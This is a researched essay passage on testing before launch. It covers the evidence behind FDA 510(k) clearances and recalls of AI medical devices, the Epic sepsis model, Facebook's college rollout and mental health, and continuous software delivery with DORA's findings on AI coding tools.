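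- The new device is for a different condition or group of patients.
- Its technology differs from the predicate's.
- Laboratory tests cannot settle the comparison.
- Somebody has discovered a new or greater risk in the predicate.

The FDA defends the 510(k) route as a way to match the level of review to a device's risk. It reports that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices are subject to a recall in the two more serious classes in any given year, and that it has barred 1,758 devices from serving as predicates since 1976.

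The main weakness is that the comparison depends on the quality of the predicate. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) point out in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that if the first device wasn't properly tested, the same gap in testing carries over to the next device and to every device that later relies on that one. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that a maker may even use a predicate that another company has voluntarily recalled.

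Windecker and colleagues examined the 903 AI devices on the FDA's public list in August 2024, 97.1% of which had come through the 510(k) route. The FDA's documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, stated that there was none for 218, and gave no information either way for the other 180. Most of the 505 studies were not trials in the usual sense. Only 12 were randomised, and another 41 followed patients forward in time. In 193, the makers ran the device on existing data, and the documents gave no design for the remaining 259.

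Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for only 34 of the 1,357 AI medical devices on the market by December 2025. Three of these trials had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as survival or a return to hospital. The researchers relied on links in FDA documents, so they may have missed some trials. By September 2026 the total had passed 1,600, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026).

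### Two studies of recalls

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices and found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled. Some devices had several recalls, and one recall could cover several devices, so the researchers counted each device in each recall as a separate event. Of the 182 events, 109 were for wrong diagnoses or measurements.

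Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. This figure probably exaggerates how early recalls come, because many of the devices were new, and a device that has been on sale for six months can only have had early recalls. Allowing for this, Lee and colleagues estimated the chance of a first recall at 3.4% in the first year and another 3.1 percentage points over the next two years combined, so the risk in the first year was about twice the yearly average for the next two.

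After adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.7). Because recalls were rare, the risk of a recall was also about 2.8 times as high.

Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with devices from private companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press public companies to launch sooner, but they did not measure how fast companies launched. The difference may also arise because public companies have more customers who can notice a fault.

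*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had catalogued. Companies had recalled 43 of them.

| What the FDA's documents say about a clinical study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated one-year risk for a typical device (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was one | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.69% (1.15% to 12.67%) |
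| There was none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.91% (1.63% to 16.81%) |
| Nothing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.40% (1.62% to 19.16%) |

Companies recalled untested devices three times as often as tested ones in the raw figures. After adjustment, the estimated risk of recall is only about a third higher for untested devices, and the uncertainty intervals for the two groups overlap almost completely. The adjusted estimates are for a device that combines software with hardware, which companies recall more often than software alone.

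### Why the results differ

The two studies hardly disagree about the raw data. Lee and colleagues had no separate category for devices whose documents say nothing about a study, and appear to have counted them as untested. If the same is done with the figures from Ren and colleagues, 30 of 398 devices without a reported study had a recall, against 13 of 505 with one, and the odds ratio is

$$\frac{30/368}{13/492} \approx 3.1.$$

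This is close to the 2.8 that Lee and colleagues found, but both teams started from the same FDA list, so this result does not independently confirm theirs.

The difference comes mainly from what each study adjusted for. Ren and colleagues adjusted for whether a device included hardware, which Lee and colleagues did not. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Hardware can overheat or lose a connection however well its maker has tested the software on patients. If makers of devices with hardware were also less likely to run clinical studies, the hardware would explain part of the gap. Ren and colleagues did not adjust for whether the company was listed, which had the largest effect in the earlier study.

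Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems reported after a device went on sale, which may hide some of the benefit of testing. Suppose a poorly tested program gives wrong results, doctors report them, and the company recalls the program. Comparing devices with the same reported problems leaves out this sequence, which is how poor testing would lead to a recall. The adjusted gap may therefore be too small, though the threefold gap may be too large.

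The studies also used different statistical methods. Lee and colleagues examined whether a device had ever been recalled, while Ren and colleagues modelled the time until the first recall, using a Bayesian method to assess more than 30 factors. With only 43 recalls, some factors would look important by chance, so the method shrinks weak effects towards zero. Ren and colleagues found that missing information about a study was a sign of higher risk, but did not find this for devices reported to have no study. The evidence about missing information was still weak, with an estimated risk 1.39 times as high and an interval from 0.84 to 3.52.

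A hospital choosing between two devices can reasonably treat the lack of a reported study as a warning sign. Neither paper shows that a study would have prevented the recalls, since makers who test their products may be more careful in other ways. The number of patients in a device's trials was also the best predictor in *PROACTIVE-AI*, a program that predicts recalls, but its developers built it on the data Lee and colleagues had collected.

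### What a recall measures

A recalled device may stay on the market. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) quotes the FDA's definition of a recall as a company's "removal or correction" of a product that breaks the laws the agency enforces. For software, the correction may be an update. Companies begin nearly all recalls voluntarily, and the FDA rarely orders one.

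A recall shows that somebody found a fault and the company acknowledged it. There is no recall if the company fixes the same fault in an ordinary update, or if a program gives poor advice and nobody notices. As with drug warnings, closer monitoring can lead to more recalls even when the products are equally safe.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that companies had recalled 5.8% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023, a lower rate than for other 510(k) devices. This is some evidence that AI devices are not unusually dangerous, but the low rate is hard to interpret because most of the devices are software with no parts to wear out, and many had been on sale for only a few years.

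Recalls can also take years to complete. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 108 of the 182 events were still unresolved when the count ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

### Reports to regulators

The FDA collects reports of device problems in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Under the rules described in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. A malfunction must be reported if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Most reports are due within 30 days, or within five if urgent action is needed to protect the public. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

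Babic and colleagues found 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Of these, 594 were about two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone. These products are not necessarily worse than the others, because the database does not record how often people use each device, and their makers may be more diligent about reporting. None of the reports said where the event happened, and about a third gave no date. The sample included two deaths, both apparently unrelated to the device.

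Reports of individual cases cannot reveal some of the most important faults in AI. Suppose a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The program's estimate may still be correct, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are far too high. Finding this fault requires comparing predictions with outcomes across many patients, so a doctor who sees one surprising case cannot tell that there is a fault to report.

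In Europe, manufacturers have to issue field safety notices when they correct a problem with a device, and national regulators publish them online. Ren and colleagues collected 179 separate notices about the AI devices in their study from the websites of 18 countries. Companies had recalled 8 of the 16 devices that appeared in both the notices and MAUDE, compared with 22 of the 826 that appeared in neither. This link is partly to be expected, because a notice in Europe and a recall in the United States may announce the same correction. Still, about half of the recalled devices appeared in neither source.

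### Problems of use

Among the recalled devices, the most common type of reported problem was in how people used them. Thirty-one devices had reports of this kind, and companies had recalled 12 of those devices. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems arise when hospitals use a device in conditions unlike those its maker intended. A study of stored images would not reveal these problems, because no doctor acts on the results.

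Some of the mistakes have little to do with AI. Babic and colleagues describe a patient who used expired test strips with the glucose meter and got a false reading, which went into the database as a malfunction. Other mistakes come from people misreading a program's output. If a program expresses risk on a logarithmic scale, for example, most people will have trouble converting the number to a probability and may make the wrong diagnosis even though the program is working as designed.

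It is less clear that problems using the devices cause recalls. Ren and colleagues recorded whether anyone had ever reported such a problem with a device, which does not prove that the problem led to the recall. Chen and colleagues looked at the official causes of 162 recalls of AI devices and found that 68 were listed as software design and only two as "use error". The findings may still be compatible. If users keep misreading a screen, the company will probably redesign it and record the cause as software design.

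### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies medical-record software to more than half of American hospitals, released a program to predict sepsis. The program calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and could alert staff when the score was high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic offered it as part of its record system without FDA clearance, so it had faced even less outside review than a 510(k) device.

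Epic reported that the program had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect program would have an AUC of 1.

In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 stays at their hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, about one in eight of which involved sepsis. It caught 843 cases, and alerts in the same number of stays chosen at random would have caught about 460.

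Epic disputed the study. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company pointed to 183 patients whom doctors had missed and the program would probably have caught. These patients had not received antibiotics in time, so they are the kind an alarm can help most. But staff would have had to check about 38 patients to find each one, and people soon learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

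The two sides got different results largely because they defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and counted sepsis as starting when a doctor acted on it, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. Hospitals wanted the program to warn doctors before they recognized sepsis themselves, but Epic's test measured whether it agreed with them.

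A later study supported this explanation. When researchers used only data from before a patient had received any tests or treatment, the program did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The Michigan result was not typical of every hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations.

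Epic released a second version in 2022, which can be tuned to each hospital's own records. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work on this version in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it did better than the old version at every site.

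The program still raises many false alarms. With the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It also gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, a limit that excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan from the evaluation. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the program saves lives.

The problem took about three years to detect, and researchers at a customer's hospital published it. They needed only ten months of ordinary hospital records. Epic or its first customers could have made the same check by running the program without alerting staff before anyone relied on it. Unlike the rare clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, this fault was common enough to show up in a short test at a single hospital.

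Hospitals were slow to replace this program, although software is in principle easy to replace. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

### Proposals for stricter and looser rules

Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA either require studies that follow patients forward in time or issue clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. An expiring clearance would let a device reach patients early, as accelerated approval does for drugs, but it would lapse automatically if the maker supplied no data. By contrast, the FDA had to go through a long procedure to withdraw its approval of Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth. A useful device could disappear, however, if a small company could not afford the study. The data would also have to be of the right kind, since Epic could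 have renewed a clearance for its first sepsis program with more results based on billing codes.

Babic and colleagues instead propose changing what manufacturers report. Every three months, a manufacturer would tell the FDA about any major change in the data used to train a device or in the conditions of its use, and check whether similar patients were getting similar results. This could reveal faults that no single patient's case can show, but it depends on manufacturers looking for problems in their own products.

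In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software that helps doctors make decisions, some of which is not legally a medical device. The law firm Covington did not consider this a fundamental move towards deregulation (*5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance*, 2026). The treatment of sepsis alerts is confusing. The National Law Review reports that the FDA no longer treats software as a device just because it supports urgent decisions, but the CITI Program, a training provider, notes that the guidance still lists urgent sepsis alarms as devices. The day after the revision, the agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

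The FDA (2026) then asked in August for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, both before and after they go on sale. Its discussion paper proposes rating devices by how independently they act and how much damage a wrong answer could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but warns that badly judged rules could delay useful tools and discourage investment. Those are real drawbacks for a device that would help patients. But running a program like Epic's for a few months without showing clinicians its results would have delayed very little of value. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital check the new version on its own patients.

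## Facebook's spread through American colleges

A company in the United States can open a website without a safety trial or anyone's approval, and Facebook's managers made speed a principle. Fortune (2012) described posters all over the company's campus that read "Done is better than perfect" and "Move fast. Break things." Engineers stayed up all night to mock up new features, and managers would scrap even the traditional profile page if somebody had a better idea.

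Mark Zuckerberg, who started Facebook as a student at Harvard, explained the slogan "Move fast and break things" to investors in *Zuckerberg Letter to Shareholders in Advance of IPO* (2012), part of the company's stock-market filing. "Move fast" was one of five company values. Zuckerberg wrote that growing companies slow down too much because they fear mistakes more than missed opportunities. In the section *The Hacker Way*, he added that people who never break anything are probably not moving fast enough. For engineers, breaking things mostly meant releasing code with bugs. In 2014 Zuckerberg replaced the slogan with "Move fast with stable infrastructure" because engineers were losing more time fixing bugs than they saved by moving fast.

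Both slogans are about faults that engineers can see. If a page fails to load, users complain within minutes and engineers can fix it the same day, so the mistake is highly corrigible by Collingridge's standard. But the best evidence that Facebook harmed people comes from a period when the site was working as intended.

### A launch that left a comparison group

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, then at other colleges in batches, and to the general public only in September 2006. At first, users needed a verified email address from a college where Facebook had opened. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, give three reasons for the gradual opening. The company had few servers, wanted to seem exclusive, and wanted each network to be full of people who already knew one another. Safety was not among the reasons, but the gradual opening meant that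 for almost two years some students had Facebook while others did not. Students joined quickly where they could, and by September 2005 the first 100 colleges had 86 accounts for every 100 undergraduates.

Comparing students who used Facebook with students who didn't would say little about what Facebook did to them. Depressed people may spend more time online, and a student whose relationship has just ended may have both a low mood and free evenings. The three economists therefore compared colleges, using a method called difference-in-differences:

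1. They found out when Facebook reached each of 775 colleges. For most of them they used archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed the newest colleges.
2. They measured how students' mental health changed at a college between a survey before that date and a survey after it.
3. They measured the change over the same period at colleges where Facebook's status had not changed.
4. They subtracted the second change from the first.

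Suppose that 25% of students are depressed at a college that is about to get Facebook, and 29% a year later. Over the same year, the share rises from 22% to 24% at a college that is still waiting for Facebook. The increase is four points at the first college and two at the second, so the estimated effect of Facebook is two points. The method compares each college with its own past, so the first college's higher starting rate doesn't affect the estimate. Anything that affected all students equally, such as a bad job market, also cancels out.

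With many colleges and dates, the same subtraction becomes a regression:

$$Y = \alpha_{\text{college}} + \delta_{\text{wave}} + \beta F + \text{controls} + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is one student's score for poor mental health. The term $\alpha$ gives each college its own usual level, and $\delta$ does the same for each wave of the survey. $F$ is 1 if the college had Facebook at the time and 0 if not, so $\beta$ is the effect of Facebook's arrival. The controls are traits such as age and sex, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else.

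The scores came from the National College Health Assessment, which the American College Health Association ran twice a year. The economists had more than 430,000 responses from 2000 to 2008. Students reported, for example, how often in the past school year they had felt so depressed that it was difficult to function, and whether they were in therapy or taking antidepressants. The survey did not ask about Facebook. To protect the colleges' privacy, the association added the semester when Facebook arrived at each college, then removed anything that could identify the college.

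### One more depressed student in fifty

After Facebook arrived, the index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.15. To convert this into a rate of depression, Braghieri and colleagues gave more than 500 students both the survey's questions and a standard depression questionnaire. They estimated that the share of students with depression rose by 2 percentage points from a base of 25%. Anxiety rose by a similar amount from a base of 16%, while the estimated changes in anorexia and bulimia were close to zero. More students also reported that poor mental health had damaged their academic work.

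The economists also estimated that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among American students between 2000 and 2019. This estimate is much weaker because they assumed that students' use of Facebook and its effect on them stayed the same for 15 years, and that the effect did not build up over time. Their own results cast doubt on the last assumption, since the harm grew with longer exposure.

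The economists think the harm came from social comparison, in which students saw their classmates' social lives and felt that their own were worse. The effects were larger for students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook's arrival also changed what students believed about how much their classmates drank, though not about other drugs, which fits what people posted at the time. The economists found no significant sign that students were losing sleep or work time to the internet, and no sign that they had become more willing to admit to mental illness. These findings are consistent with social comparison but do not prove it, because a student who lives off campus and sees photographs of a party may be unhappy at being left out without comparing herself with anyone.

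### What else could explain the result

The colleges that got Facebook early were more selective, and their students were richer and already had worse mental health. Fixed differences like these cancel out, but the result would be wrong if mental health at those colleges had already been getting worse faster than elsewhere. The economists found no sign of this in the eight semesters before Facebook arrived. When they allowed each group of colleges its own steady trend, the estimate fell only to 0.077. They also compared students who answered the same survey at the same college but had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time because they had enrolled in different years. This comparison, which does not depend on colleges having similar trends, also suggested harm.

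Late in the rollout, the regression compares colleges that are just getting Facebook with colleges that already have it. If the harm grows with time, it is still increasing at the earlier colleges, so the comparison understates the effect. Four newer statistical methods avoid such comparisons, and all gave similar results. But they cover only the first two semesters after Facebook's arrival, because after that hardly any colleges without Facebook were left to compare against.

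The weakest part of the study is the survey sample. Colleges joined and left the survey as they liked, and on average only 37% of the students they approached responded. The simplest regression gave an effect of 0.137, which fell to 0.085 once the economists added controls and allowed for each college's usual level. Some doubt about the exact size of the effect is therefore reasonable. But something else could explain the whole result only if it was harmful and reached the colleges in the same order and at the same time as Facebook.

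The paper appeared in November 2022, more than 18 years after Facebook opened at Harvard. Researchers outside the company wrote it, using data from a general health survey and an archive of old web pages.

### Paying people to leave

Researchers have also studied the effect of leaving a platform by paying randomly chosen people to stop using it. In the largest such study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. They paid about a quarter of them $150 to stay away for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week. Both groups therefore knew the study was about leaving, and the experiment measured the effect of the extra five weeks away. Participants then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed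 or anxious in the past four weeks.

| Study and group | What changed | Size of the effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Braghieri and colleagues, college students | Facebook arrived | 0.085 worse |
| Allcott and colleagues, adult Facebook users | They left Facebook | 0.060 better |
| Allcott and colleagues, adult Instagram users | They left Instagram | 0.041 better |
| Allcott and colleagues, women aged 18–24 | They left Instagram | 0.111 better |
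| Average of seven earlier experiments | People left for one to four weeks | 0.11 better |

The economics blog Marginal Revolution reported the results in 2025 under the title *Is this a lot or a little?* The effect is small for an average person. Leaving either platform had about the same effect as moving 3.8% of people up one step on the scale, for instance from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The Facebook effect is about 22% of what an average psychological treatment achieves, and the Instagram effect about 15%. The Instagram result also missed the researchers' preset threshold for statistical significance once they adjusted for the many outcomes they were testing. The larger figure for young women needs confirmation because the researchers had not planned to analyse that group separately, though it fits public worries about Instagram.

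These experiments probably understate what the platforms do to a community. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it on them, so the study largely measured the effect of swapping one app for another. It also took individuals off the platforms while their friends stayed on. A student can leave Facebook in a minute, but leaving alone does not restore campus life as it was in 2003, before students arranged parties on the site. The harm depends on social response, which Parson found especially hard to control.

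The study has other limitations whose effects on the results are harder to predict. Meta, which owns both platforms, invited people to take part, and fewer than 1% of them completed the study. The answers covered a tense election season, although the researchers found no evidence that politics drove the effect. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but the outside academics took no pay from the company and had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

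### The argument that the harm is small or unproven

In a 2024 *Nature* review of a book by Jonathan Haidt, the psychologist Candice Odgers argued that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects of social media on young people and found small, mixed or no associations. Most of the data were correlational, and studies that followed people over time suggested that teenagers with existing problems used the platforms more. Haidt, a social psychologist, blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in mental illness among the young.

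Odgers is right to distrust the correlations. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual correlational methods to their own participants, the results were wrong in unpredictable directions, sometimes showing benefit where the experiment showed harm. This is an equally good reason to doubt the correlational studies that found no effect. Odgers's point about troubled teenagers doesn't explain the college result, because students' depression could not have caused Facebook to open at their college.

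However, the good evidence does not show how years on Instagram affect a 13-year-old, which is the question that most worries parents. Braghieri and colleagues studied college students using a simple site with no news feed, and Allcott and colleagues studied adults for a few weeks. Between 2008 and 2022, psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect of leaving Instagram for five weeks at that age is about 17% as large, but Allcott and colleagues warn that the comparison does not show how much of the trend Instagram caused.

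### What the company knew

In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal research that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had taken from Facebook. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. In another slide, from March 2020, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The company replied that the studies were small and that on most of the issues they covered, more girls said Instagram helped than hurt. The slides are weak evidence of harm because people are poor judges of what causes their moods and there was no comparison group. They do show that employees suspected a problem nearly two years before the public heard of it.

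In court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, school districts suing Meta said that the company had run its own experiment around 2020, called Project Mercury, and had found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The districts accused Meta of ending the work and keeping the result to itself, while Meta said it had stopped because the method was flawed. Researchers outside Meta already had similar evidence by then, as the earliest of the seven experiments in the table dates from 2016, but they couldn't repeat the test on a very large scale, as Meta could.

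Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that the first lawsuit by an individual user to reach a verdict ended on 25 March 2026, a day after a New Mexico jury decided against Meta in a case about harm to children. In the individual user's case, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded the user, a young woman, $6 million. A judge refused to overturn that verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In August, the judge in the New Mexico case ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly to fund treatment for young people, according to AP's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

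In the states' joint case, which opened that month, their lawyer told the jury that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to mental health, while Meta called its safety practices the best in the industry, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*. A week later Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to 47 states, so the jury never decided what the company knew. The next trial of individual claims, also in Los Angeles, ended during jury selection. Meta settled with both teenagers, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that the last defendant, the maker of Snapchat, settled soon afterwards. In October, Meta received a separate $25 billion penalty in New Mexico for misleading users about privacy and hate speech, not for harming their mental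 health.

The Los Angeles verdict and the settlements are not good evidence of how common the harm is. The jury decided what had happened to one woman, and companies settle for many reasons, including fear of what a jury might award. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, lists product changes that the settlement with the states requires, including a hard cap on children's daily use, no push notifications during school hours and limits on social-comparison features such as "like" counts. The limits on social comparison address the mechanism that Braghieri and colleagues proposed, but Facebook had no "like" button in 2004 and 2005. If profiles and photographs were enough to cause the harm then, hiding "like" counts may not remove it.

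### Whether a test could have found it

No ordinary test before the Harvard launch would have revealed this harm. A hundred volunteers trying the site in a laboratory would not have seen their own friends on it, and an effect of this size would have been invisible in so small a group. In a simple randomised trial, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations is about

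$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2},$$

which for 0.085 comes to about 2,200. But Facebook is of little use to a student whose friends can't join, so the trial would have had to give it to whole colleges at once. Students at the same college share teachers, weather and exam dates, and therefore tell researchers less than the same number of unconnected people would. If 1% of the variation in mental health lies between colleges and 500 students answer at each, the trial needs about six times as many people, or roughly 26 colleges with Facebook and 26 without.

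Facebook was open to 34 colleges by the middle of June 2004, four months after it started, so the staggered launch was roughly large enough to serve as a test of the site's effects. A test would probably have needed more colleges, since the economists' margin of error was wide even with 360,000 usable responses. But in a planned study, the company could also have drawn lots for the order in which colleges joined, surveyed the same colleges every semester and recorded who used the site.

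Even without such a plan, students had given nearly all the useful answers by the end of 2005, when most colleges had Facebook and no comparison group remained. Someone could have matched the survey to the launch dates in the first half of 2006, before Facebook opened to the general public, but nobody did. The idea that people suffer from comparing themselves with others was hardly new, as psychologists had been studying social comparison since the 1950s. Facebook's staff were tracking whether students joined and came back, and by those measures the launch was a great success.

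Knowing about the harm might not have changed much. Students wanted the site, and Braghieri and colleagues stress that their result does not show that social media is bad on balance, because social media also makes it easier to keep in touch with distant friends and family. An extra case of depression among every 50 students is serious, but a company could have weighed it against those benefits and carried on, or tried to redesign the profile page.

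A slower launch would have been useful only if somebody had been measuring Facebook's effects. Researchers could then have used two more years of comparison with colleges still waiting for the site to see whether the harm kept growing after the second semester or faded as students got used to it. After Facebook opened to the public, no similar comparison group remained in American colleges, and researchers who wanted to know how the site affected people had to pay them to leave it.

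## Software updates: many small releases, and one that went to everyone at once

Facebook's engineers could fix a broken page the day it broke, and many companies that run websites and apps now work the same way. They update their software often, sometimes many times a day, and provide the best evidence that speed and safety can go together. In July 2024, however, a security company sent a faulty update to all its customers at once and crashed millions of computers.

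### How continuous delivery works

A little over a decade ago, many companies dared to release new software only once a year. Each release took hundreds of error-prone manual steps and often caused chaos anyway, as the software researcher Gene Kim recalls in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). Continuous delivery replaces the big yearly release with a stream of small ones:

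1. A programmer makes a small change and saves it in a version control system, which keeps every earlier version.
2. Automated tests run on the new version, usually within minutes.
3. If it passes, the company gives it to a small share of users or computers. Engineers call this first group the canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas.
4. Engineers compare crashes and errors in the first group with the normal level.
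5. If they see no trouble they widen the release in stages, and if they do see trouble they restore the earlier version.

Splitting up a release makes faults easier to trace and remove, but doesn't reduce their number. Suppose a company makes 200 changes in a year, each with a 1% chance of containing a fault. It should expect two faults whether it releases the changes together or one at a time. If it releases them together, there is an 87% chance ($1-0.99^{200}$) that the release contains at least one fault. If it does, engineers have 200 changes to check, or 19,900 pairs if the fault comes from two changes interacting, and restoring the old version also removes all the good changes. If the company releases the changes one at a time, it should expect 198 releases to go well, and after each of the other two the engineers know which change to remove.

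### What DORA found about fast teams

Most of the evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group that grew out of a 2013 study by Kim, Nicole Forsgren and Jez Humble. It became part of Google Cloud in 2018. DORA measures how a team releases software in five ways:

- Deployment frequency is how often the team releases.
- Lead time is how long a finished change takes to reach users.
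- Change failure rate is the share of releases that need immediate repair.
- Recovery time is how long the repair takes.
- Rework rate is the share of releases that the team had not planned and made only to fix a problem users had met.

DORA combines frequency, lead time and recovery time into a measure of throughput, and the other two into a measure of instability. In summer 2025 it surveyed nearly 5,000 people who work in technology. About 16% said their organisation released several times a day, and 24% said once a month or less. Failure was common, with 38% estimating that more than 16% of their changes caused trouble for users.

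DORA then sorted the respondents' teams into seven profiles by their answers about speed, stability, burnout and other matters.

| Profile | Share of respondents | Speed of release | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonious high-achievers | 20% | High | High |
| Pragmatic performers | 20% | Above average | High |
| Stable and methodical | 15% | Low | High |
| Constrained by process | 17% | Not given, but processes are inefficient | High |
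| Legacy bottleneck | 11% | Regular updates | Low |
| High impact, low cadence | 7% | Low | Low |
| Foundational challenges | 10% | Low | Low |

DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability "is a myth", because the two best profiles, with 40% of respondents, do well on both. The table does show that a team can be fast and stable, but speeding up does not make a team stable. Another 15% of respondents work on teams that are slow and stable, with good products and little burnout, and 11% work on teams that release regularly and keep breaking things.

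The failure rate can also mislead, because it measures the share of releases that fail, not the number of failures. For example, a team that releases 12 times a year, with a failure rate of 25% and two days to repair each failure, would have three failures and six days of trouble. A team that releases 250 times a year, fails 4% of the time and recovers in an hour would have ten failures but only ten hours of trouble. Most users would prefer the second team, but the first is the better choice if a single failure could do permanent damage, because it has fewer failures.

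The survey has two larger weaknesses. Respondents estimate their own figures, so people who are proud of their team may exaggerate both its speed and its reliability, making the two appear linked. Cause may also run the other way, because a team whose software is simple and sound can safely release it often. DORA adjusts for the differences between respondents that it considers important, but says that its results are comparisons and that it does not want to give "false assurances" about causes. A company could test this by randomly choosing which teams release daily and which monthly. Until one does, the case for small releases rests as much on the reasoning that a fault is easier to find among fewer changes as on the survey.

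### More code from AI, and less stability

AI coding tools let programmers produce changes much faster, so the safeguards may not keep up. In 2024 DORA estimated that each 25% increase in the use of AI was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. In its 2025 survey, 90% of respondents used AI at work, and heavier use was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. The link with instability appears to be the stronger of the two. RedMonk, a firm of industry analysts, points out that DORA changed its measures in 2025, which may explain part of the apparent improvement in throughput.

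Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to weak controls. If a team's tests, version control and feedback are poor, more changes mean more breakages. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that speed improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

DORA found no sign that AI offsets the harm from more failures by helping teams repair them quickly. It checked whether instability did less damage where people used AI more, but unstable releases still went with worse products and more burnout.

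These results describe an earlier way of working, when most respondents (61% in mid-2025) had never let an AI agent change code without direct oversight. DORA's *ROI of AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a guide to return on investment, doesn't settle how things have changed since. In its sample calculation, the failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, at a cost of $344,000 in downtime, but InfoQ (2026) makes clear that the rise is an assumption. DX, which sells software for measuring engineers' work, reports that failure rates have become more erratic, with many organisations' rates swinging by three percentage points either way, against an industry benchmark of 4%. It believes that AI amplified the swings but did not create them.

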